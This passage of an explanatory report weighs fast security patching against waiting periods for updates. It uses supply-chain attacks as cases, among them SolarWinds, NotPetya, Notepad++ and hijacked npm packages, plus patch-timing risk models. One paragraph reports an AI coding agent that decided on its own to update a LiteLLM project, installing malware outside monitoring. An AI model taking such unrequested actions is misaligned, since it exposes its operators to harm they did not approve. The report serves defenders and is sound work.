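In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. In the part of the ruling that matters most for suppliers, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge found that this allegation and a public admission by CrowdStrike's president were together enough to state a claim. The ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was negligent, because at that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026.

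The contract between CrowdStrike and Delta limits damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the limit to hold even if Delta wins, in which case Delta would receive a few million dollars of the $550 million it claims. Georgia law also restricts claims that go beyond a contract, and the judge rejected some of Delta's arguments for that reason, as Jones reported for The Register. Courts are often less willing to let a contract protect a company from its own gross negligence than from ordinary carelessness, so the outcome may depend heavily on whether Delta can prove gross negligence.

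When a faulty update disrupts a company, its own customers can also sue it. Delta passengers are suing the airline over refunds, and in January 2026 a federal judge let them revive some claims that the court had dismissed (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). The US government also investigated Delta and closed the case in 2026 (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*). A company that accepts automatic updates therefore still has duties to its customers when an update fails, whatever it can recover from the supplier.

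A repair deadline also involves a regulator, which has told the company to make repairs quickly. The exceptions in the rules compared earlier cover late or missing repairs. None of the five key actions in CISA's summary of its directive is about testing a patch or reversing a faulty one.

These exceptions protect a company that patches late for good reason, but they do not settle who pays if it patches on time and the patch stops a hospital's records system. The company would have to rely on its contracts and on ordinary negligence law, where it could cite the deadline as a reason for moving quickly. That argument would be stronger if the company had first tested the patch on a few machines, since even a three-day deadline leaves time for that.

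## When the update channel is compromised

An attacker who compromises a supplier's update channel, the systems and credentials used to build, sign and deliver updates, can send out malicious code that automatic updaters install like any other release. An organisation that installs every update within hours will install the malicious one just as quickly. Trying a patch on a few machines first will show whether it crashes them, but probably won't reveal hidden code designed to do nothing suspicious during the test.

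### Why a machine accepts an update

A build system turns programmers' source code into a file that customers can install. The supplier uses a secret key to create a signature for the file, a short code that anyone can check with the matching public key. The check fails if the file has changed after signing. A delivery server sends out the file, and an updater program on the customer's machine should check the signature before installing anything.

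What attackers can do depends on where they get in:

- In the source code or the build system, they can add malicious code before the supplier signs the file, so the signature is genuine.
- With the signing key or a publishing password, they can issue a release in the supplier's name.
- On the delivery server, they can send customers a different file. An updater that checks signatures will reject it, but some updaters check badly or not at all.

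Developers often share open-source code through a public registry, where they upload packages (ready-made pieces of code) that other developers' tools download. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm. A modern JavaScript application uses hundreds or thousands of packages, most of which its developers never look at, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). Most npm packages are maintained by one person or a small team, so an attacker who steals a single account may be able to reach every application that uses its packages.

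### Suppliers that delivered an attack

M.E.Doc is accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. In 2017 attackers got into its supplier's systems and hid a backdoor in updates released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, according to the security company ESET. On 27 June they used the backdoor to send out NotPetya, a program that spread through each victim's network and made the computers unusable. It hit multinationals with offices in Ukraine, including Maersk and Merck, and the White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

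The backdoor had gone unnoticed for more than ten weeks. ESET found that the updates released between the malicious ones didn't contain it. A company that always waited seven days before updating would probably have had a clean version on 27 June, but only because the attackers struck five days after their last malicious release.

Waiting to install updates would not have protected SolarWinds' customers. Attackers altered the build system for Orion, the company's network monitoring program, to insert a backdoor before SolarWinds signed the software. Updates released between March and June 2020 contained the backdoor. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, which probably helped it get through customers' tests. The security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. By then, about 18,000 customers had installed it. The attackers,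 whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence, had also used it to go further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

The attack on Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, was much smaller and more selective. From June 2025 attackers had access to the shared server that hosted the Notepad++ website, and they redirected some users' update requests to their own servers. The hosting provider told the developer, Don Ho, that the attackers had searched for the Notepad++ domain specifically and might have known that its updater checked files poorly, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

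The provider said the server was compromised until 2 September and that the attackers could still redirect traffic until 2 December because they had kept stolen credentials. According to Windows Report's *Notepad++ Updates Hijacked in State-Sponsored Attack, Developers Respond*, early reports pointed to victims in telecommunications and finance in East Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks* reports that only people who used the built-in updater were at risk, not those who downloaded the installer from the website by hand.

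### Hijacked packages

Attacks on open-source packages usually reach far more people and end much sooner. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up his login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The code replaced the addresses in cryptocurrency payments. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

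Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), appeared a week later. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm looked for publishing tokens, which let software upload releases without a password. It used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, which then infected other developers. Researchers noticed it about a day after the first infected release, and a second version appeared in November. Datadog counts over 1,300 compromised npm packages from both versions and an earlier attack called s1ngularity.

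Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* covers more than 400 incidents from January to July 2026. Of the 311 with a confirmed registry, 156, or about half, began on npm.

In March 2026 attackers hit three widely used projects in under two weeks. One was axios, which JavaScript programs use to fetch data over the internet. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that the attackers took over a maintainer's account and infected both the current and the older release lines within 39 minutes. npm removed the malicious versions within three hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the attack to North Korea and says Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

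Malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models, were online for a few hours. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that decided on its own to update a project using LiteLLM, which installed the malware. The project was an experiment outside the company's monitoring, and staff found the infection only because the computer was unusually busy.

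The suspected source of the LiteLLM attack was Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. Attackers replaced existing versions of Trivy, so even users who had deliberately stayed on an older version could receive the malicious code. Waiting until a version reaches a certain age before installing it does not protect against this.

Self-spreading attacks continued through the summer. On 1 June attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages, according to Unit 42. On 14 July attackers published five malicious versions of AsyncAPI packages within about ninety minutes, according to Microsoft (2026). In August a worm known as ChainDrop hit 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster (2026). Almost all of those installs came from a few packages hit at the start of the outbreak. Three of them together had more than 450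 million downloads a week, according to Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads*.

Some attackers now hijack a project's automated build instead of stealing a password. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports research by the data company Databricks showing that the most downloaded packages compromised in the August wave were republished this way. In November attackers misused the release process of Ethersphere, a decentralised file storage project, to distribute a malicious package and a malicious desktop application, as described in The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). These attacks resemble SolarWinds on a smaller scale, because the malicious release comes from the genuine build system.

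### How long malicious releases stay available

A waiting period is a delay before installing a new release, so that others can find a fault or malicious code first. It works only if someone finds the problem and removes the release before the wait ends.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Of the 40 with a known removal time, none stayed online longer than 2.5 days, so waiting three days before installing new releases would have kept out as many of them as waiting seven.

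Those 12 attacks were all well documented, and attacks that people find quickly may also be the ones they write about most. Santos-Grueiro also measured how soon a security advisory appeared for each of 4,229 malicious versions of hijacked npm packages, and the results were less favourable.

| Waiting period | Malicious releases kept out, 12 documented attacks | npm versions with an advisory by then |
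|---|---|---|
| One day | 36 of 41 | 76% |
| Three days | 40 of 41 | Between 76% and 83% |
| Seven days | 40 of 41 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 | 90% |

Advisories often come out after npm has already removed a release, so the percentages probably understate how much a wait would have kept out. Even so, extending the wait from one day to seven adds only seven percentage points.

These figures count releases, not installations. For a rough estimate of installations, suppose 1,000 organisations each check for updates once a day, at random times, and install the newest release. A malicious release that is online for 3.1 hours reaches about 130 of them, and a wait of one, three or seven days prevents all 130 installations. A release that is online for 2.5 days reaches all 1,000. A one-day wait prevents none of these installations, because the release is still online for 36 hours after the wait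 ends, but a three-day wait prevents them all. None of the three waits would have helped against a backdoor like the one in Orion, which went unnoticed for nine months.

Daily update checks are common. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that 56.2% of the checking schedules set in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, were daily. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one package within a day of its release.

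Hijacking a popular package puts far more downloads at risk than publishing a new malicious one. In the Databricks study, hijacked packages were 7% of about 5,400 malicious npm packages but accounted for more than 99% of the downloads at risk. Attackers had created the rest themselves, and such packages can last far longer because few people look at them. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that eight such packages, in a campaign called MALFEX that began in August 2023, had only about 40,000 downloads between them. Axios, with 100 million downloads a week, gets that many in about four minutes.

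Removing a malicious package from one place may not be enough either. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious packages for the Go programming language and found that the public mirror that Go tools download from could still serve them after their source had disappeared from GitHub. An organisation that waits a week before downloading from such a mirror could still install the malicious version.

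### Waiting against a deadline

Installing an update as soon as it is released closes an n-day before attackers can use it, but it also lets in any malicious release that nobody has noticed yet. Waiting three days to install uses up all of CISA's shortest deadline if both periods start at the same time, and India's 12-hour expectation is too short for even a one-day wait.

CISA's deadline starts when it lists the flaw, and the waiting period starts when the supplier releases the patch, so the two often start at different times. CISA listed the React flaw two days after the patch, so a three-day wait would have ended one day into the deadline. The problem with React was that attacks had started within hours of the patch's release.

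An organisation can also test during the wait. In the worked example of a three-day repair, staff spend 24 hours testing the patch on spare machines, so a one-day wait that runs at the same time adds nothing to the total. The test machines would be the first to run any malicious code, so they should have no passwords or tokens worth stealing and no route to the live network.

A short wait before installing new releases would have stopped several of the largest attacks. Researchers found the malicious axios versions about three hours after release, and the s1ngularity packages were online for about four. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both, though it calls that an aggressive minimum and mentions a week as the usual recommendation.

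Organisations can avoid much of the conflict by handling the two kinds of update differently. Heffner, writing on a personal blog, recommends patching known exploited flaws quickly and delaying routine updates. Most new releases of a package fix no flaw that attackers are using, so delaying them adds little risk. The main tools now work this way too.

### Waiting periods in practice

The update tool Renovate introduced a waiting period before adopting new releases in 2019, for stability. npm lets developers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. After the attacks of 2025, other tools added waiting periods for security. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Willison, 2026), a summary of Nesbitt (2026), notes that pnpm and Yarn, two package managers that download npm packages, did so in September 2025. npm's own tool followed in February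 2026.

Few projects used these settings while they were optional. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 (about 9%) turned on Dependabot's waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice. One project misspelled the setting, so Dependabot did not delay its updates.

Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing an update to a new release, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Current versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but still install a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements. Santos-Grueiro recommends setting the period explicitly, because pnpm then enforces it strictly.

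Dependabot's default wait doesn't apply to security updates, which it proposes immediately. This exemption gives attackers a reason to present a malicious release as a security fix. Writing "urgent security fix" in the release notes isn't enough to trigger the exemption, because Dependabot relies on GitHub's database of advisories. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account could submit a false advisory, but GitHub reviews advisories before it confirms them. Developers may be easier to fool, since one who reads that a release fixes a serious flaw may install it by hand and skip the wait.

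An attacker could also publish a malicious release just after a genuine fix and describe it as a correction. Users would have little reason to suspect it, because genuine fixes sometimes need correcting, as React's did. An organisation can reduce this risk by waiving its waiting period only for the exact version named in an advisory that someone outside the project has checked, and not for later releases.

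Exempting a whole package is riskier. pnpm blocked a genuine axios release, 0.30.3, because it lacked the evidence of origin that earlier releases had. A user who responded by exempting every version of axios would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public projects with exemptions for whole packages.

### If everyone waits

A waiting period before installing updates seems to work only if someone else installs them first. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that these delays depend on "the pain and suffering of others". On this view, people who didn't set a delay get hacked, and everyone else benefits from the warning. If everyone waited three days, nobody would discover a compromised update until the fourth.

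The objection is not decisive, because security companies run scanners that examine new packages whether or not anyone installs them. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested one on 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main Python registry, over 37 days. The scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, few enough for one person to check.

GitHub's advisory database also provides indirect evidence. It gained more than 6,500 advisories for npm malware in the year to May 2026. If the pattern in the Databricks study holds, most of these packages had almost no downloads, so scanners probably found many of them before any victim did.

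Hijacked packages may be easier still for scanners to catch. Databricks found that attackers had added or changed an installation script in 78% of hijacked versions. These scripts run as soon as someone installs the package. A scanner can look for the change by comparing the new version with the last one.

None of this proves that scanners find most malicious releases, since nobody can count the ones they miss. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of Shai-Hulud got past npm's malware scanning in four releases in September 2026. A scanner from another company, Aikido, detected it. At least one company found its LiteLLM infection because a computer slowed down. Attackers may also start to write code that stays inactive until the usual wait has passed. The SolarWinds attackers' code also stayed inactive at first, though for other reasons. Longer waits don't solve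 that problem, because attackers can read the default settings and delay their code to match.

Still, if everyone waited briefly before updating, warnings would come from scanners but no longer from accidental victims. That is probably worthwhile when scanners can recognise a malicious release. Otherwise, the wait would delay discovery by about as long as it delayed the harm. Paterson also objects that each tool and project has to adopt the delay separately, but the defaults in Dependabot and pnpm have removed some of that work.

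### Separate keys, public logs and reproducible builds

Keeping the signing key away from the delivery server protects against attackers who control only that server. It would have stopped the Notepad++ attack if the updater had checked signatures properly, which the developer has since fixed. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company itself signed the malicious file. It is unclear whether it would have stopped the M.E.Doc attack, since ESET thought the attackers had probably obtained the program's source code and may have had wider access.

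On npm, signatures offer less protection than they appear to. The registry signs every release with its own key, so the signature shows only that the file came from npm.

A public log records every release where anyone can see it. Go's log also ensures that everyone who requests a given version gets the same file. An updater that refused any file missing from such a log would have stopped the Notepad++ attackers from sending a special file to chosen victims. A log doesn't stop an attacker who has hijacked a maintainer's account, because the malicious release is logged too, but the maintainer may notice an entry he didn't make.

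A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source code and get an identical file. If the files differ, something got in during the build. Comparing builds this way would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. Customers did not have Orion's source code, so SolarWinds would have had to run the second build itself, on a separate system. It now builds its software several times in parallel.

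Comparing release files with public source code would also have helped with XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems. An attacker spent more than two years winning the trust of its maintainer and in early 2024 released a version with a backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) reports that the release file did not match the project's public source code. Valsorda expects it to be a long time before systems automatically reject files that don't match.

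### Proof of where a release was built

Provenance is a signed record of which source code and which automated build produced a release. An attacker who steals a token and uploads a file by hand usually leaves no such record. npm's related system, trusted publishing, lets an approved build upload releases without a long-lived token.

Since November 2025 pnpm has offered an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on the 41 malicious releases and found that it would have flagged 17, in five of the 12 attacks. It would have caught both malicious axios versions but missed the malicious releases of chalk and debug, because neither package had ever published provenance.

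The rule caught 17 of the 41 releases, fewer than a one-day wait would have, but those 17 included all five that outlasted the wait. The two defences together would therefore have stopped all 41. This result probably overstates how well the rule works, since the attackers were not trying to evade it. With the access they had, they could have got 15 of the 17 past it by adding evidence of their own.

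The rule also blocks some genuine releases. With it switched on, the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages failed to install. In 14 of those cases the cause was semver 6.3.1, which fixes a known vulnerability. A maintainer had published it by hand, without provenance, so pnpm reported a possible takeover. This kind of check can flag a security fix for an old version as an attack, and a company working to a deadline may respond by switching the check off.

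Provenance doesn't help when attackers control the build. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the project's own trusted build, and the rule would have flagged none of them. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports that the September 2026 campaign used a hijacked package with valid provenance. Build approvals can also be faulty. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 packages were open to hijacking because someone else could claim a project name that npm still trusted. GitHub, which owns npm, now cancels such approvals if they are not confirmed within 48 hours.

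The table shows which defences would have worked at each point of entry, assuming that users or their tools actually made the checks.

| Where attackers got in | Wait of three to seven days | Separate signing key | Public log | Reproducible build | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted role in the project (XZ Utils) | No | No | No | Yes | Only if it had to match the public source |
| Supplier's build system (SolarWinds) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
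| Package's automated build (GHAPPIER) | If found in time | No | No | Only if the public source was clean | No |
| Publishing account (axios, chalk) | Yes | Yes, but npm has no such key | No | Yes | axios yes, chalk no |
| Delivery server (Notepad++) | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the updater compared files | Yes |

Maintainers can also make the first break-in harder. Valsorda sorted 18 compromises from 2024 and 2025 by how the attackers first got in. In five, they phished maintainers' login details. In another five, they exploited a GitHub feature that runs a project's automation, with its privileges, on material submitted by strangers. The maintainer of chalk and debug used two-factor authentication, but with codes that an attacker could trick him into revealing. Valsorda recommends passkeys, which work only on the genuine website, so a fake site can't collect anything useful.

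npm also lets a package refuse uploads made with a token. Santos-Grueiro estimates that this would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases and none of the 21 that came from a hijacked account. A newer option called staged publishing holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. This puts back some of the human approval that automatic patching takes out, and at much lower cost, because one person at the supplier approves a release once instead of every customer doing so separately.

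## Weighing speed against waiting

Whether a company should wait before installing an update depends on the system, and some simple arithmetic shows how much.

### One calculation for three dangers

Suppose a supplier releases a security patch and a company installs it *t* days later. An expected loss is the cost of an event multiplied by its chance. The company's total expected loss is:

L(*t*) = *a* × *A* × *t* + (*f* × *F* + *m* × *M*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

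- *a* is the chance, on any one day, that attackers exploit the flaw on this system, and *A* is the cost if they do.
- *f* is the chance that the update is faulty, and *F* is the cost of installing it.
- *m* is the chance that the update is malicious, and *M* is the cost of installing it.
- *h* is the number of days in which other people's discoveries halve the remaining danger from a bad update.

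In this invented example, an update has a 1% chance of being faulty, which would cause a loss of 50 units, and a 0.01% chance of being malicious, which would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 0.5 and 0.1. If both halve every day, the expected loss from a bad update after *t* days is 0.6 × 2^−*t*.

An attack also causes a loss of 1,000 units. Waiting therefore adds 2 units of expected loss a day for an internet-facing server with a 0.2% daily chance of attack, and 0.1 units for an internal server with a 0.01% chance.

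| Wait | Expected loss, exposed server | Expected loss, internal server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 days | 4.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 days | 6.08 | 0.38 |
| 7 days | 14.00 | 0.70 |

At first, waiting removes update risk at a rate of about 0.42 units a day (0.6 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2), and that rate halves daily. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it adds. On the exposed server it never does, so the company should install the update at once. On the internal server it does for about two days, until the rate falls to 0.1. Waiting more than about six days there is worse than not waiting at all.

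With these costs, updating immediately is better than waiting when the daily chance of attack is above about one in 2,400. The chance is far lower for routine updates that fix no exploitable flaw.

### The inputs that matter most

Changing one input at a time gives these best waiting times:

| Change to the example | Exposed server | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 2.1 days |
| Attack ten times less likely | 1.1 days | 5.4 days |
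| Attack ten times more likely | 0 days | 0 days |
| Faulty update has a 5% chance | 0 days | 4.2 days |
| Faulty update costs as much as an attack | 1.8 days | 6.1 days |
| Malicious update ten times more likely | 0 days | 3.4 days |
| Dangers halve every 12 hours | 0 days | 1.5 days |
| Dangers halve every four days | 0 days | 0.2 days |

The chance of an attack matters most, because it can differ by a factor of ten or more between two machines in the same building. The next most important factor is how much harm a faulty update would do compared with an attack. If a bad patch would stop a hospital's records system for days, the hospital may have good reason to delay patching even an exposed server.

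When others take longer to find bad updates, a company doesn't necessarily need to wait longer, because each day of waiting adds less safety. On the internal server, the best wait never exceeds about 2.2 days, however fast or slow discovery is.

Waiting when the server is exposed is also a much worse mistake than installing at once when it is internal. Installing at once on the internal server is 0.25 units worse than the best choice, while waiting two days on an exposed one is 3.55 units worse. A company that isn't sure which kind it has should therefore wait only if it is at least 93% confident that the server is internal. An automated inventory that wrongly labels an exposed server as internal could therefore lead to a large loss.

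By the same arithmetic, a full day of testing adds 2 units of attack risk for the exposed server, over three times as much as testing could remove. A half-hour first stage adds about 0.04 units, so it is worthwhile if it removes at least 7% of the danger from a bad update. Catching a fault that crashes machines immediately, like CrowdStrike's, easily justifies a half-hour delay.

### How realistic the curves are

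Some evidence suggests that the risk of installing an update falls with time after its release. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) followed two Microsoft patches that had no known problems on release. Administrators then reported faults online, and Microsoft issued several corrections. Tanaka and colleagues cite research showing that developers go back to an earlier version after a bad release, which waiting can help them avoid. But the risk falls only because other people are looking for problems, and it hardly falls at all for a backdoor like the one in SolarWinds' software.

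The straight line for attacks is a cruder approximation. Attack risk may stay near zero until someone writes an exploit, then climb quickly and eventually fade as attackers lose interest. In the NetScaler case, six weeks passed before researchers showed how to take over the device, while attacks on React began within hours. A company that knew no attack would come for four days could wait that long even on an exposed server, but companies rarely know this. In the example, waiting at all on the exposed server is worthwhile only if the company is about 80% sure that attacks will not start straight away.

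AI makes that confidence harder to justify. According to Cosandal and colleagues, the attacker in the PaperCut campaign used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits. The attacker first ran code on a real victim's machine in under four hours and later compromised at least 440 exposed systems in 48 countries.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the expected loss from attacks into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected loss, and no single part explained most of the increase. Nine security experts who made estimates for one scenario disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about the chances of success. So the input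 that matters most in the waiting calculation is also one of the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the same caution applies to the invented figures here.

### Ten days or thirty

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) compared the same two pressures before suppliers commonly installed updates automatically. Its rule is to patch as soon as the expected cost of a bad patch, plus the work of installing it, is no greater than the expected cost of a break-in. If installation takes almost no work, the timing depends only on the chance that the patch is bad, the chance of a break-in, and how much harder it is to recover from a break-in than from a bad patch.

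One study covered 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 24 had no patch to judge. Suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches (18%). Three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty. Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days.

The number of newly discovered problems levelled off after about 10 days and again after about 30, so Beattie and colleagues recommended patching at one of those points. They did not base this advice on the chance of a break-in, which they could not estimate because many victims reported nothing and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable. They accepted that a site at very high risk, with the resources to test, should patch immediately.

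Their figures give a similar answer in the model above. With an 18% chance of a bad patch and a danger that halves every 17.5 days, the best wait for the internal server is about 32 days, while the exposed server should still install patches at once. This assumes every revised patch would have cost 50 units. If the average cost was five, the internal server should install at once too. Many revisions probably fixed minor faults, so the cost of a typical bad patch matters as much as how common bad patches are.

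Beattie and colleagues also say that the best time to install is where the two risk curves cross, but the total loss is not always lowest there. On the exposed server, the curves cross after about six hours, when the total is 1.0 units, compared with 0.6 for installing immediately. Their rule therefore recommends waiting too long on the machines where waiting is most dangerous.

Later work is more detailed but still needs local estimates. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, for example, treat each patch as a shock to both the secrecy of an organisation's data and the availability of its systems, and work out separate timings for users' machines and for the network. Beattie and colleagues noted, half joking, that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it.

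### Twelve years of state-linked attacks

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) uses the attack data that Beattie's team lacked. It covers more than 350 campaigns run between 2008 and January 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups often linked to governments. Two researchers independently read over 500 reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The campaigns used 118 different vulnerabilities.

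They then worked out which version of each of five common Windows programs (Office, Flash Player, Acrobat Reader, Air and Java) a company would have had installed each month under different update strategies. They counted a campaign as a success if it could exploit an installed version at any time. About 70 campaigns used flaws in these programs.

Most reports gave only the month of an attack, so when an update and an attack fell in the same month, their order was unknown. Di Tizio and colleagues calculated each result twice, once assuming the update came first and once assuming the attack did.

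| Strategy | Updates installed | Campaigns that succeed if the update comes first | If the attack comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every update at once | 360 | 22% | 58% |
| Install every update one month late | 357 | 58% | 64% |
| Fix only published flaws, one month late | 44 | 61% | 67% |
| Install every update three months late | 350 | 72% | 75% |
| Fix only published flaws, three months late | 44 | 74% | 76% |
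| Install every update seven months late | 337 | 86% | 88% |
| Fix only published flaws, seven months late | 44 | 85% | 86% |

These figures are the shares of campaigns that succeed against a company they target, not a company's yearly risk of a break-in. Di Tizio and colleagues say the odds of compromise are 4.9 times higher with a one-month delay than with immediate updating. Odds compare successes with failures, so the chance of compromise rises by less, from 22% to 58%.

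A company that can't update immediately gains little from installing every release. If it updates only to fix published flaws, it installs 12% as many updates and faces nearly the same risk. Paying for early information about undisclosed flaws made no significant difference. These results support CISA's decision to speed up a few repairs and postpone many others. The follow-up, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), describes the choice as either updating immediately or accepting that waiting to update until a flaw is published is as safe as always moving to the newest version.

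The gap between 22% and 58% matters most for short deadlines. It comes from campaigns that began in the same month as the update, about a third of those studied. For these, a few days could decide the outcome, but the data can't show how much better a three-day deadline is than a 14-day one.

Faster attacks probably put more campaigns into that group, which makes a one-month delay worse than it was between 2008 and 2020. They also weaken the strategy of waiting for a published flaw, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing versions before a warning reaches customers.

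Two other features limit how well the study applies to today's deadlines. The five programs run on users' computers, and attackers mostly reached them through deceptive emails, whereas CISA's three-day deadlines apply mainly to internet-facing machines. The study also replays old attacks as if the attackers would have done the same whatever the victim's strategy. If every company fixed only published flaws, though, attackers would have more reason to use unpublished ones. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) uses a game with simulated vulnerabilities to show that such replays can misrank patching rules when attackers adapt to them.

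### Whether faster patching prevents harm

The best evidence that deadlines work covers repairs, not break-ins. By the time CISA's catalogue passed 1,000 entries, federal agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of the listed flaws under BOD 22-01. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of catalogued flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at those agencies. Agencies fixed catalogued flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines.

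State and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which the directive didn't bind, give a rough comparison. Among those that had signed up for CISA's scanning service, the share of long-open flaws fell by 31%. The directive may explain much of the difference between them and the organizations it did bind, but the two groups aren't alike, and scanning probably encouraged both to patch faster.

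According to The Record's *CISA decrease in known exploited vulnerabilities on government systems*, Goldstein also told Congress that agencies' attack surface from internet-reachable catalogued flaws shrank by 79% between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, even as the catalogue grew. Fewer open flaws should mean fewer break-ins, but none of these figures measures break-ins. Moody's statistics do, but they show only a correlation between long-open flaws and breaches.

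Deliberately vulnerable machines give more direct evidence. Beattie and colleagues describe the Honeynet project, which put such machines on the internet to watch attackers. An old Linux system with flaws that had been public for months could be compromised in as little as a few days. Its owners gave attackers no special reason to choose it, so the result shows how quickly untargeted scanning finds an unpatched machine, but not how many ordinary machines are compromised this way.

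How quickly defenders needed to patch varied from attack to attack. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 used a flaw that had had a patch for months, so even monthly updates would have closed that route. In the case JPCERT/CC described, the first intruder reached a Japanese server two days after the React patch came out, and installing the patch sooner would probably have kept that intruder out. CISA listed the flaw on the day of the break-in, so a three-day deadline counted from the listing would have been too late. Customers who patched PaperCut within three days of disclosure were ahead of the AI-assisted campaign, but not of the attackers who had used the flaws as zero-days.

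These cases show that a patch would have blocked a particular route, but the attacker might have tried another and still harmed the organisation. They are also easier to find than cases where a company patched in time, because those companies have no incident to report.

Faster installation also seems to help more than faster patch-writing. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the share of systems that attackers can exploit by multiplying the share still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists. Using data from before today's AI agents, it estimates that the exploitable share peaks at 41%, 55 days after disclosure, and is still 8.5% after a year. Removing all the time suppliers spend writing patches made only a small difference to the exploitable share over time, while cutting the average installation delay to a fifth appeared to help more.

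If AI made exploits available immediately, the exploitable share would equal the unpatched share, which starts at 100%. Most machines in the Qualys data went unpatched for at least a week, so installing patches faster would matter even more.

### Break-ins that a patch cannot undo

Even with immediate updating, 22% of campaigns in the study by Di Tizio and colleagues still succeeded under the favourable assumption. Of the 162 campaigns in the full database that exploited any vulnerability, 43 used at least one flaw that was not yet public. Another 190 campaigns used no known software vulnerability.

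A patch released after a zero-day attack also does not remove intruders who are already inside. Suppose the exposed server faced the same 0.2% daily chance of attack for 30 days before the patch came out. The chance that attackers are already inside is then about 6%, and the expected loss is about 60 units, a hundred times the expected loss from a bad update. That probably overstates the risk for most companies, since attackers often save zero-days for chosen targets. Even if the risk were a tenth as large, checking for a break-in would matter more than installing the patch today rather than tomorrow.

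For flaws that attackers use routinely, CISA, FBI and NSA's *2023 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2024) tells organisations to look for signs of compromise before they patch. In the example, spending two hours collecting evidence that the patch could destroy adds only about 0.17 units of attack risk. A company can automate that step too, by having the update tool save the machine's memory and logs before it restarts anything.

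### Blocking or disconnecting first

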